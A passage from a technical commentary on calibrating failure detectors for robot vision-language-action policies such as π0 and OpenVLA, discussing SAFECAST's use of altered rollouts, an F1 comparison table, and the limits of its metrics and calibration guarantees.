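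The same experiment would measure how taking tasks from training for the third set affects detection. A detector trained on fewer tasks may separate failures from successes less well, and a correctly calibrated threshold on a weaker score could catch fewer failures than a slightly wrong threshold on a stronger one. This loss is probably small when there are many tasks, but it could be severe with ten or 13. A user with so few tasks might do better to train on all of them and treat the level as approximate until some successes on the new task are available.

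### Calibrating on deliberately altered rollouts

*SAFECAST* prepares the detector for changed conditions by adding distracting objects to the scene, rewording the instruction, or both, and then running the policy again. It sets a functional band on the successful runs from the original and altered conditions together. For π0, there are 45 original and 53 altered successes in simulation, and 14 and 9 on the real robot.

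If altered successes score higher than ordinary ones, including them in the calibration set raises the threshold and reduces false alarms under similar alterations. According to the paper, this does not restore the exchangeability guarantee under arbitrary shifts, and detection may still get worse under changes outside the altered set.

Changing only the calibration data produced modest gains. The table gives the F1 score averaged over levels from 10% to 90%. F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The test rollouts came from changed conditions, including some new tasks on the real robot.

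| Method | π0, simulation | OpenVLA, simulation | π0, real robot | π0-FAST, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE* | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Altered rollouts in calibration only | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Altered rollouts in training and calibration | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Alarm on every rollout | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

On the real robot with π0, an alarm on every rollout would have had a higher F1 than any of the detectors, so F1 is a poor guide to whether a threshold is useful there. The paper also reports larger gains in the area under a curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate. But the curve is drawn only through the points produced by the paper's nine levels, and an alarm on every rollout has an area of zero. A calibration set that spreads those points further apart can therefore increase the area even if the detector is no better at distinguishing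 failures. The main results don't compare the false-alarm rate at each level with the level itself, and a user would need that comparison before relying on the threshold.

One *SAFECAST* experiment comes closer to the separation between training and calibration tasks that hierarchical calibration needs. The researchers trained the detector entirely in simulation and set its band on altered rollouts from the real robot. This worked better than using the smaller real dataset for both training and calibration. Because the detector had not trained on the real tasks used to set its threshold, prior exposure could not have made their scores artificially low. The result shows that training and calibration tasks can be kept separate without ruining detection. However, it gives no bound for the next task, because the band still pooled rollouts from all tasks and the researchers chose the tasks and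 alterations themselves.
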